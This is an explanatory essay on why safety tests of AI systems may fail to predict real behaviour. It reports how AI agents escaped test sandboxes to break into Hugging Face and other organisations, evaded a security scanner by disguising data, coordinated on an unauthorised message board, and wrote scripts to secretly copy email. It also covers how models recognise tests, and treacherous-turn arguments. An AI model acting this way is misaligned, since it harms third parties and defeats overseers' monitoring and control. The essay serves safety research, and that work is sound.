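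But on the measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance for GPT-5.4, the method did no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Many rates had barely changed. The method's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mostly to differences between their test system and the live one, which they say they have since addressed.

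Agents are harder to test this way because their next action depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI staff. With no extra information, the imitation fooled a judge in 11.6% of comparisons with the real record. With the original code, past tool responses and read-only access to services, this rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart.

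Outsiders lack such records. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A company can also use its records as a benchmark for other tests. The developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its model mentions a test in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except for attempted jailbreaks, where the model sometimes named the trick. The developer thinks this may be a good habit.

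#### Realism without temptation

However, ordinary conversations seldom give a concealer a reason to misbehave. Most ChatGPT users, for example, won't give an AI control of a laboratory. A system waiting for a real opportunity would behave well in rebuilt conversations whether or not it recognised them, so it would again be as likely to pass as a safe system. The method is best at measuring everyday misbehaviour, and its forecasts of that are valuable.

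Souly and colleagues built a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from its tools and the messages it exchanges with the company's servers. They then ran everyday tasks through it, taken from their own institute's use of the real program. When they showed models a real record and a simulated one, most did worse than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the simulated record contained a chance to sabotage safety research, every model they tried recognised it more often. The task gave the test away, since the tools and messages were no less realistic.

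They argue that this kind of recognition may matter less than it seems, because if real jobs of the same sort would arouse the same suspicion, a model would behave in them as it did in the test. That seems right for a model that is equally suspicious in both, but a capable agent doing real work for months might find evidence that no test could imitate. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of four models, but they acknowledge that they might have missed a model that sabotages only when it is very confident it won't be caught.

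*Improving Evaluation Realism* describes a compromise called LURE, which replays a real record of an agent's work and adds a temptation only at the end, as the test. Everything before the temptation is authentic, but a researcher still wrote the temptation.

### Looking inside the model

The other way to make passing informative is to collect evidence that a system with something to hide can't easily control. Yudkowsky suggested recording a system's thinking so that people would catch its first intention to hide anything. The easiest version is to read what a model writes before it answers, but OpenAI's account of o3 shows how quickly this evidence can become ambiguous. In a scenario about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7% between the end of ability training and release, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have acquired better reasons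 for behaving well, or it may have stopped writing down its old ones. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which. Attempts to repair a flaw can similarly hide it instead of removing it.

Heidari and colleagues studied the internal activations of six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in activations to get a direction. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed along it. At the best layer of every model, the score separated real chats from test questions with a value above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.7, the score puts three in ten pairs of a real chat and a test question in the wrong order.

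The models almost never remarked on being tested. A judge found no sign of recognition in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal score also poorly predicted which prompts would draw a remark. The correlation was below 0.19 for every model, and for four of the six it was no better than with a randomly chosen direction. A developer who relies on remarks, as Beam's developer did, may therefore miss much of the recognition that matters.

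The internal score can also be wrong. The chats and the test questions differed in style and subject as well as purpose, so the score may partly reflect those differences, and comparing it with a random direction does little to rule this out. At some layers the score did worse than guessing. The best evidence that it means something comes from steering. When Heidari and colleagues pushed four of the models towards the "evaluator" side, the judge's rating of how openly the models recognised a test rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This shows that the direction influences what a model says about tests, but the researchers did not measure whether it changes how safely the model acts.

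In principle, steering offers the experiment that the con man example lacks. Researchers could turn recognition down, rerun the tests and see whether the model still passes. The overlap with refusal is one obstacle. Another is that strong steering damages the model, and Qwen3-32B gave empty answers at some settings. Steering may also be too weak where it is most needed. In the model organism with the marker, the best steering methods controlled the marker less well than a sentence in the instructions did, even though the researchers knew exactly which habit they were trying to switch off.

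Developers also need to keep such measurements out of training. OpenAI warns that a model trained against its own written reasoning, or against a detector in its activations, may get better at avoiding detection. If researchers use an internal score only for checking, it could at least help them discard the tests that a model most clearly recognises. The score would be worth validating first on model organisms that behave well only when they recognise a test, which is close to what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend for safety assessments in general. They add that this check assumes a model is not choosing its answers to defeat it.

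## Rare failures and tests realistic enough to do harm

Even a test that no model could distinguish from real use could miss rare failures if researchers ran too few cases. A safety test usually contains hundreds or thousands of cases, while people send popular models billions of requests a day. A failure that happens once in 100,000 requests will probably not appear in the test, but will happen thousands of times a day after release.

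The closer a test comes to real use, the more damage a system can do during the test. Within ten days of each other in July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that agents in their own tests had acted against real organisations or people.

### How much a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability *p* each time, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

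$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the *rule of three*, researchers who see no failures in *n* tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
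|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

So a system can pass 3,000 tests and still fail 1,000 times a day. The real rate may be far lower, or zero. But a system that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass all 3,000 tests about one time in twenty, so the tests can't rule out that rate. One failure in the 3,000 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly one in 630. If the developer then repairs the system, strictly speaking the count of tests starts again from zero, because nobody has tested the repaired version.

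High-stakes tasks need far longer test records. Suppose a system will carry out an irreversible operation 1,000 times, and its owners will accept at most a 1% chance of even one failure. The failure rate then has to be below one in 100,000, which takes 300,000 tests without a failure to establish.

The rule assumes that the test cases are like a random sample of what the system will meet in real use. If 1% of real requests are of a kind the tests never included, the tests put no limit on failures among those requests, and the overall failure rate could be 1.1% instead of 0.1%. Summer Yue's agent could have passed any number of tests on her toy inbox without meeting a mailbox large enough to make it lose its instructions.

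The bound also assumes that every failure is noticed. If the checks catch only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and the clean record gives no sign of this. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, object that agent benchmarks typically record only whether the final result was right. A coding agent that fails through a small syntax error then gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code. For rare events such as a deleted database, Kirgis and colleagues advise searching the logs so as to miss as few cases as possible, even if this raises some false alarms, because people can easily dismiss a handful of them.

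### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Recording only whether a test failed leaves out how likely it was to fail. A prompt that drew a harmless answer may have had one chance in ten of drawing a harmful one, or one chance in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured this chance, which they call the prompt's *elicitation probability*. They wanted to predict failures that had not yet occurred.

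Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the worst prompts get worse at a predictable rate. Let *Q(n)* be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Then, for large *n*,

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants, which they estimated from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. The formula means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *Q* by the same fraction.

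In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Between these two points −log *Q* falls by a third, and the forecast assumes that it falls by another third with each further factor of ten:

| Number of prompts (*n*) | −log *Q(n)* | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt, roughly |
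|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.4 | 26% |

The developer would probably have seen no harmful answer in the test. But among a million prompts from users, the worst would draw a harmful answer about one time in four. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, such values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel pattern.

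Their main experiments used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of these and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they give developers false confidence.

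The choice of method mattered more for predicting how many prompts would exceed a given level of risk. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while those from the simpler method were off by a factor of 2,000 or more. A developer could allow for the smaller error, for instance with a tenfold safety margin, but the larger one makes a forecast useless.

Jones and colleagues also estimated the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment is harmful, which is

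$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

where *p_i* is the elicitation probability of prompt *i*. This can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous. With 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance, it is 63%. Their forecasts of it from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

#### Where the forecasts stop

The experiments used Anthropic's 2024 models and covered deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Nobody checked the forecasts against a real deployment of billions of requests, which would have cost too much to simulate. Each forecast is based on ten prompts, so it also depends on which prompts happened to be in the test.

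In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific piece of text, which they could read directly from the model. To estimate the probability of any useful answer, they had to sample 100 to 500 answers per prompt. That is feasible for chat, but an agent's task may last hours, and long test tasks are scarce. Their experiments on misbehaviour such as power-seeking used multiple-choice questions, which are a poor guide to what agents do.

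Like the rule of three, the method assumes that tests and real uses come from the same distribution. People who want harmful answers change their prompts once they learn what works, and Jones and colleagues did not study this. The forecast also depends on a trend being visible in the test. The model that misbehaved when asked about a fishing trip would have shown almost no trend in a test without fish, and the same is true of a model that recognised every test. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) thought that any numerical estimate of the risk from a system that conceals its aims would very likely be badly calibrated. A forecast based on openly visible failures gives no reason to disagree.

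Developers can instead search for failures by optimising prompts until something goes wrong. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures too rare to matter, or miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. OpenAI uses AI agents for this kind of search alongside fixed tests and monitoring of real use. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a report on an OpenAI article of December 2026, the results depend on the searchers' access and resources and do not show how often a problem occurs in practice. A search can establish that a failure exists, but developers still need sampling or a forecast to judge how often it will happen.

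### When test agents reached real systems

OpenAI's test measured how well models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work, and it explained in its first disclosure, on 21 July, that it wanted to estimate the models' maximum ability (OpenAI, 2026). The test was meant to run in isolation, but agents found a way onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

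*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found when OpenAI let them investigate. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board. According to METR's own summary, reproduced in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

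OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to tasks with no known solution. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed to earn a point. They continued because they had read that the scoring program made a further check. OpenAI's version didn't make that check, so the attack improved no scores.

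Earlier signs had appeared in May, when one agent left a note for other agents during training on 12 May and another reached the internet on 26 May. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

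#### Six runs in 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, in one case as early as April. The prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the access.

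Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500. If Anthropic had reviewed a random sample of 3,000 runs, it would have had an 88% chance of finding none of these cases. It could then have concluded, using the rule of three, only that the rate was probably below one in 1,000. It could find the cases because it reviewed all the runs.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company, it noted in its reasoning that the company was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing malicious software would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published it. The software ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so that it was available. A newer internal model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic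 hopes this means that better models behave better, but says that three uncontrolled cases can't establish it.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims, and for most of the runs that seems fair. It seems less fair for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising a real company. The Mythos 5 case also raises the reverse of the usual worry about test recognition. A model that mistakes real use for a test may do things it would otherwise refuse, much as the agent at PocketOS apparently mistook the live system for a rehearsal copy.

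#### Ten runs in 122

AISI had connected its agents to the internet and disabled the developers' filters to find out what a capable attacker could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting harm.

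| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The other five models had no failures in 44 runs combined, but this means little. Even if they all had the same failure rate, it would only show that the rate was below about 7%. The task was also unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions misled the agent into thinking it could only succeed by going beyond what AISI had intended. Agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake doesn't explain every failure.

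AISI's account also gives reason to doubt that test runs are independent. One agent left public messages for other agents on the same task, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. At OpenAI, one agent's discovery reached hundreds of others through the message board. When runs can affect each other in this way, 100 of them may all pass or all fail together. The rule of three treats them as 100 separate pieces of evidence, so it gives a bound that is much too tight.

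#### Why the safeguards were off

All three organisations tested models with fewer protections than the public versions have, because protections can prevent testers from measuring what a model can do. Removing them makes the test more dangerous than ordinary use of the same model. OpenAI later found that running the model with the software and instructions of its public chatbot could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during this test by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had not run its monitors of models' reasoning on these tests. In late August, it reported that its monitoring system at that time would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But since the incident OpenAI had added automatic alerts and used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence about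 the monitoring it had in July.

Testing a safety heuristic involves the same conflict. To learn whether an agent follows the rule about asking first, researchers have to remove the filters that would stop a forbidden action anyway, because otherwise the result may reflect the filters instead. Researchers can reduce the danger by blocking the action and counting the attempt, as Yu and colleagues did in their simulated bank. But a blocked agent may try another route, which is how several of these incidents developed.

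The three organisations have since tightened their tests in similar ways. OpenAI built stronger isolation and now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever it trains or tests its most capable models with tools. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and requires testers to justify internet access. Anthropic pointed out that stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented its incidents. These changes make tests safer, but some also make them less realistic, because real-world agents have internet access and no one lists every system they should leave alone.

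### From simulation to wider release

Developers usually compromise by increasing realism and risk together in stages. They begin with a simulation, move to a staging copy of the real system, let a small group use the system under close watch, and then release it more widely.

Common failures are easiest to find in simulation. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) used language models and seven hand-written examples for each of 16 kinds of risk to produce 1,072 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, an agent handles building permits while a user presses it to finish. The records list a fire-safety inspection as outstanding, but the agent marks the permit as complete. In a real office, people might then have moved into the building. Judges rated an average of 47.1% of runs unsafe across the 12 agents tested, so even a small sample would reveal a problem.

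The same design provides only weak evidence about rare or slow failures. Most of the scenarios are variations on a few examples, so finding no failures in all 1,072 would be weaker evidence of a low failure rate than the rule of three suggests. Each run lasted at most four turns, except in a smaller check with ten. Jia and colleagues nonetheless include a category for instability over long tasks, and agents behaved unsafely more than 60% of the time in that category.

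A staging copy adds real software and its complications, and its safety depends entirely on its separation from everything else. OpenAI's test environment was a staging copy that needed a service for installing software packages, and agents used that service to get out. A copy without such connections would have been safer, but agents could not have done some of the ordinary work the test required.

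### What limited use found

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives a detailed public account of the third stage. It concerns an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave a limited number of its own staff access and monitored the results. It suspended access after seeing failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

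In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's rules, which called for public submissions. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness and then posted its result. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. The tests had therefore looked adequate partly because no model had been persistent enough to expose their limits.

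In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner stopped it, the model disguised what it was sending and told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI's controls judged one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even though the sequence was not.

OpenAI made four changes before it restored access:

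- It turned the observed failures into new tests, and reports that improvements on these led to safer behaviour in use.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because it had found that models got worse at this as a task went on.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and intervene.

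To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is limited because OpenAI gives no counts and tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure that had prompted them, which is again the problem of fitting a method to its test. One of the misses OpenAI rated as low severity was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

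OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but without the number of sessions, nobody can turn that into a bound on the failure rate. Limited release worked roughly as intended for the staff who used the model, but the safeguards covered only that use. The test in which agents attacked Hugging Face took place during the same weeks. It was more dangerous, and OpenAI had deliberately left these protections out of it.

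### What staged release can contain

Each stage limits how many people a failure can affect and gives developers time to react, but the limit is looser when access grows quickly. After *n* uses without a failure, by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. A next stage ten times as large could therefore contain as many as 30 failures, whether *n* is 1,000 or ten million, while one twice as large could contain as many as six. Growing from 1,000 uses to a billion takes six tenfold steps or about 20 doublings, so doubling is safer but much slower.

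Monitoring reduces the number of failures further. If a monitor catches 90% of failures and developers stop at the first one it catches, about 1.1 failures happen on average, including that one. This is a good result when a failure wastes an hour of work, but not when a single failure can destroy a company's only copy of its data.

| Kind of harm | Can staged release contain it? |
|---|---|
| Common and reversible, such as files moved to the wrong folder | Yes. It appears early and affects few people |
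| Rare, such as a failure once in a million uses | Partly. A trial of 10,000 uses has a 1% chance of showing it |
| Delayed, such as a flaw in code that matters months later | Only if the stage lasts long enough |
| Dependent on scale, such as many agents sharing discoveries | Not if the trial involves only a few agents |
| Spreading beyond the trial, such as published files or stolen passwords | No. Stopping the system does not recall them |
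| Irreversible and severe at the first occurrence | No |

The contest shows how quickly harm can become impossible to undo. OpenAI soon withdrew the model's public submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing at the time. The submission revealed a useful training trick, but a stolen password or a dangerous design would have been just as hard to recall.

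Monitoring more use also turns up more incidents to examine. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, relayed an Axios report that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unwanted behaviour. Some are near misses that no one would have thought to test for. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected that the cause was training meant to make models resist malicious instructions. If so, a safety measure had introduced a new failure, which is a reason to restart the count of clean tests after each repair.

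Near misses are also useful for forecasting failures. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during real use to monitor how close a model is to failing. If that number rises, a developer could slow the release before a failure occurs.

Staged release begins only when someone outside the test uses the system, and the July incidents happened before that. Balesni and colleagues had warned in 2024 that a system could cause unacceptable harm during training, testing or internal use, and that a short sequence of actions might be enough to cause it. Developers therefore need to apply the limits of a careful release to tests as well. They can also make more harms reversible by delaying deletions, holding outgoing messages or keeping backups where the agent can't reach them. At PocketOS, the agent could reach the backups.

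## Whether evidence from safe tests reaches the first dangerous task

Backups, delays and staged release all depend on people being able to step in after a failure. Developers may one day build a system that could prevent this, for instance by copying itself beyond their reach. The first task it does with that ability would be at the top of the test scale. That task could not serve as a test, because people might be unable to respond if it went badly, so all the evidence about it has to come from lower levels.

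Researchers disagree about how well evidence from safe tests applies to the first dangerous task. Some expect behaviour to change at that task, for reasons that tests at the lower levels can't detect. Others think the step up to it can be about as small as the earlier steps.

### Adding one option

Yudkowsky calls a break of this kind a *context disaster*. A system does good while it is weak or confined, then does harm once it becomes more capable or gains freedom, although it still makes decisions in the same way. *Context disaster*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, compares the situations before and after this change to two barrels. Balls drawn from one barrel are evidence about the other only to the extent that the barrels are alike.

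On its own this proves little, since a sceptic could equally ask whether the mass of the electron changed on 1 January 2017. Arbital therefore gives specific reasons to expect the barrels to differ. The main one is "more options, more problems". Suppose programmers build an AI that produces as many smiles as it can, because they use smiles as a proxy for happiness. The numbers here are invented, and zero stands for not running the AI at all:

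| Option | Smiles per day | Benefit to people per day |
|---|---|---|
| Do the assigned work badly | 20 | 1 |
| Do the assigned work well | 100 | 10 |
| Give people heroin | 500 | −1,000 |

While the AI has only the first two options, the one with the most smiles also does the most good. Once it can obtain heroin, choosing the option with the most smiles means choosing heroin. No test limited to the first two rows can distinguish an AI that wants smiles from one that wants people to be happy, because both do the assigned work well.

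In the formal version, *V* measures benefit to people and *U* is the quantity the AI maximises. Π₁ is the set of plans open to the AI at an early time *t*, and Π₂ is the larger set open to it at a later time *u*. The AI's own expectations carry the letter *P*, and the programmers' carry *Q*. The AI's choices at the two times are

$$\pi_1 = \underset{\pi \in \Pi_1}{\operatorname{optimum}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P,t}[U \mid \pi] \qquad \pi_2 = \underset{\pi \in \Pi_2}{\operatorname{optimum}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P,u}[U \mid \pi]$$

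where "optimum" means the best plan the AI has found. More options have caused more problems when

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q,t}[V \mid \pi_1] > 0 \qquad \mathbb{E}_{P,t}[V \mid \pi_1] > 0 \qquad \mathbb{E}_{P,u}[V \mid \pi_2] < 0$$

Early on, the programmers and the AI both expect the AI's plan to do good. Later, without anyone having deceived anyone, the AI applies the same rule to a larger set of plans and picks one that it expects to do harm.

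A treacherous turn differs in one sign. The middle condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{P,t}[V \mid \pi_1] < 0$$

so the AI already expects its plan to end badly while the programmers still expect it to end well. Suppose the AI in the table can obtain heroin from the start, but the programmers will rewrite its goal the day after it does so. In 100 days it will be beyond their reach. Over 1,000 days, using heroin at once yields 500 smiles on the first day and 100 a day afterwards, or 100,400 in total. Working well for 100 days and then switching yields 460,000. The AI therefore spends the first 100 days doing what a trustworthy one would do, which is the con man's strategy.

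Arbital uses "revving into the red" for the remaining cases, in which a system behaves strangely simply because it does more computation. For example, an AI may behave sensibly while it considers only ordinary explanations of what it sees, but later think of bizarre possibilities with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes, which come to dominate its decisions.

Experiments support part of this. Some of Pan and colleagues' larger networks switched to a harmful strategy that smaller ones had missed, but others did not. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the true score fell gradually and predictably as the number of options grew. The formal version also assumes that the AI acts as if it had one consistent goal, which Hägele and colleagues' results on long tasks call into question.

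The argument would be much weaker if researchers repeatedly gave systems a new, highly rewarding but harmful option and the systems turned it down at every size. That would suggest that training had taught them something closer to *V* than to a proxy. These refusals would not rule out a treacherous turn unless the researchers also knew that the systems believed the option was real.

Arbital lists more ordinary ways testing before release could fail. The least careful developer may also be the fastest. If no system passes the tests, somebody may eventually lower the standard. People may also fail to keep the system confined during the tests, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

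### Only one attempt

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the point in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. They argue that developers must get an AI's aims right Before, while it cannot yet kill them or resist correction, and that the result must still hold After, when it can.

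This argument doesn't assume any particular flaw in the AI. An AI that people can safely test has no realistic option of overpowering them and doesn't believe it has one. The AI whose behaviour matters most has that option and knows it, and even careful tests can't remove this important difference.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to choosing a dictator. Suppose you were thinking of giving your colleague Bob control of the country, and first made him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abused his power. He might behave very well while the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job. Abusing pretend power in front of them is a very different option from ordering the army to intimidate parliament.

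They argue that researchers could trick a weaker AI into believing it could take over, and train it not to, only if the AI were dumb enough to fool. An AI that has been told about a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built it and understands it in detail. Researchers could instead read the AI's internal states to predict what it would do with real power, but that prediction would rest on a theory of how minds change as they become far more capable, which nobody could have tested by then. Having several powerful AIs police one another has the same problem, because this would also have to work the first time.

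They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt, as space probe designers have, but only with strong theories and reliable tools, which they think AI research lacks. Even a strong theory can mislead. They imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for an interstellar delivery and will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Physicists who had just discovered Newton's mechanics would have an enormous record of successful predictions, but the delivery would fail at speeds close to that of light. Almost the only warning would be small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

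Launching trial probes at steadily higher speeds would have saved the delivery, because the error in Newton's formula for the energy of a moving object grows gradually. The formula's result is 0.75% too low at a tenth of the speed of light, 19% too low at half and 69% too low at nine tenths, so engineers would have seen the theory going wrong long before they relied on it. The physicists in the story are in danger because they have tested only low speeds. Whether AI developers are in the same position depends on whether any intermediate levels exist between harmless systems and the first dangerous one.

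No test done Before could refute the strict form of the argument, because by definition no such test shows what happens After. But the argument also doesn't establish how likely a bad outcome is, since Bob might turn out to be a good dictator. A Lawfare review of the book called its central thesis unproven and listed three questions it leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

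The authors' pessimism is easier to test. They think researchers understand AI too poorly to predict how it will change. Their comparison with the Newtonian physicists would look much weaker if a theory written down in advance correctly predicted how the inner workings and behaviour of AI would change over several successive generations.

### What laboratories can study in advance

In December 2022 Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center, debated this question online with Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory before it became catastrophic and test whether their remedies worked. If deception turned out to be a real problem, he thought there was a better than even chance that they could study that too.

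He suggested an experiment that would reproduce the dangerous step in the laboratory. Researchers give a model an overseer that corrects it whenever it cheats, but make the overseer weak enough for a capable model to disable. They then train more and more capable models. At some point, a model may behave well throughout its training and then disable the overseer without any failed attempts beforehand. That would be strong evidence against dismissing the danger because AI has been nice so far, and researchers could use the same setup to check which remedies prevent the switch. Because the overseer is weak, the model doesn't have to be very powerful to disable it. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the model still has no real power over anyone.

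Christiano also argued that developers can choose methods that have no reason to break just as the stakes rise. If a method depends on understanding a model's internal workings, researchers can check whether they understand those of today's models. If it depends on the model being unable to tell a staged temptation from a real one, they can measure how well it tells them apart. OpenAI has since made a similar measurement and found that GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all conventional tests. This result counts against methods that depend on disguise, but it supports Christiano's claim that people can check such conditions early.

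Alfour doubted that good behaviour in the laboratory would carry over to the world. He expected systems to start representing knowledge in new ways, for instance by keeping notes on the internet, so researchers who examined only the model's weights would miss part of what the system knows. Christiano asked when this would happen, since researchers could study such changes if they were frequent. If there were only one, he thought somebody should explain why it would come just before a catastrophe. Alfour answered that the change need not coincide with the catastrophe and might only come too late for people to study it properly.

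#### The planner and its supervisor

Alfour's best example concerned planning. Suppose a supervising AI can judge plans that reach one day ahead, and a planning AI has learned not to propose bad ones. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a harmful plan that unfolds slowly. The supervisor approves it because it has never learned to judge plans that long.

Christiano said the problem lay in the step where the planner gains its new ability. In the design he was defending, the planner and the supervisor are parts of one model and learn from the same data, so whatever teaches the planner to predict years ahead should also teach the supervisor. He asked for a mechanism that would help only the planner, and Alfour did not give one that satisfied him.

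Alfour then said the problem could also arise outside the model, because a model with notes, tools and many copies of itself forms a larger system that might pursue aims no single part represents. Christiano agreed that this was possible in principle and that the usual methods would do little about it. He compared the change to the effect of writing on human culture. He expected AI systems to be better than people at handling it by the time it became serious, so he thought the main job was to build trustworthy systems first. This was still their main disagreement when they ran out of time.

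The attack on Hugging Face lends some support to Alfour's worry, because tests of a single agent could not have shown what hundreds of agents would do together. But it was also the kind of visible, non-catastrophic failure that Christiano thought people could learn from.

#### How Christiano's plan could fail

Christiano saw two main ways for his plan to fail. Evaluations of the AI's decisions might not be good enough, or the model might do well in training only in order to pursue other aims later. He also expected trouble with the evidence itself:

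- Researchers might demonstrate the danger without being able to fix it or estimate it precisely, and gain only a short delay. He guessed three to six months if the risk looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in his typical bad case.
- Deception might appear in dangerous systems without ever having appeared in the laboratory.
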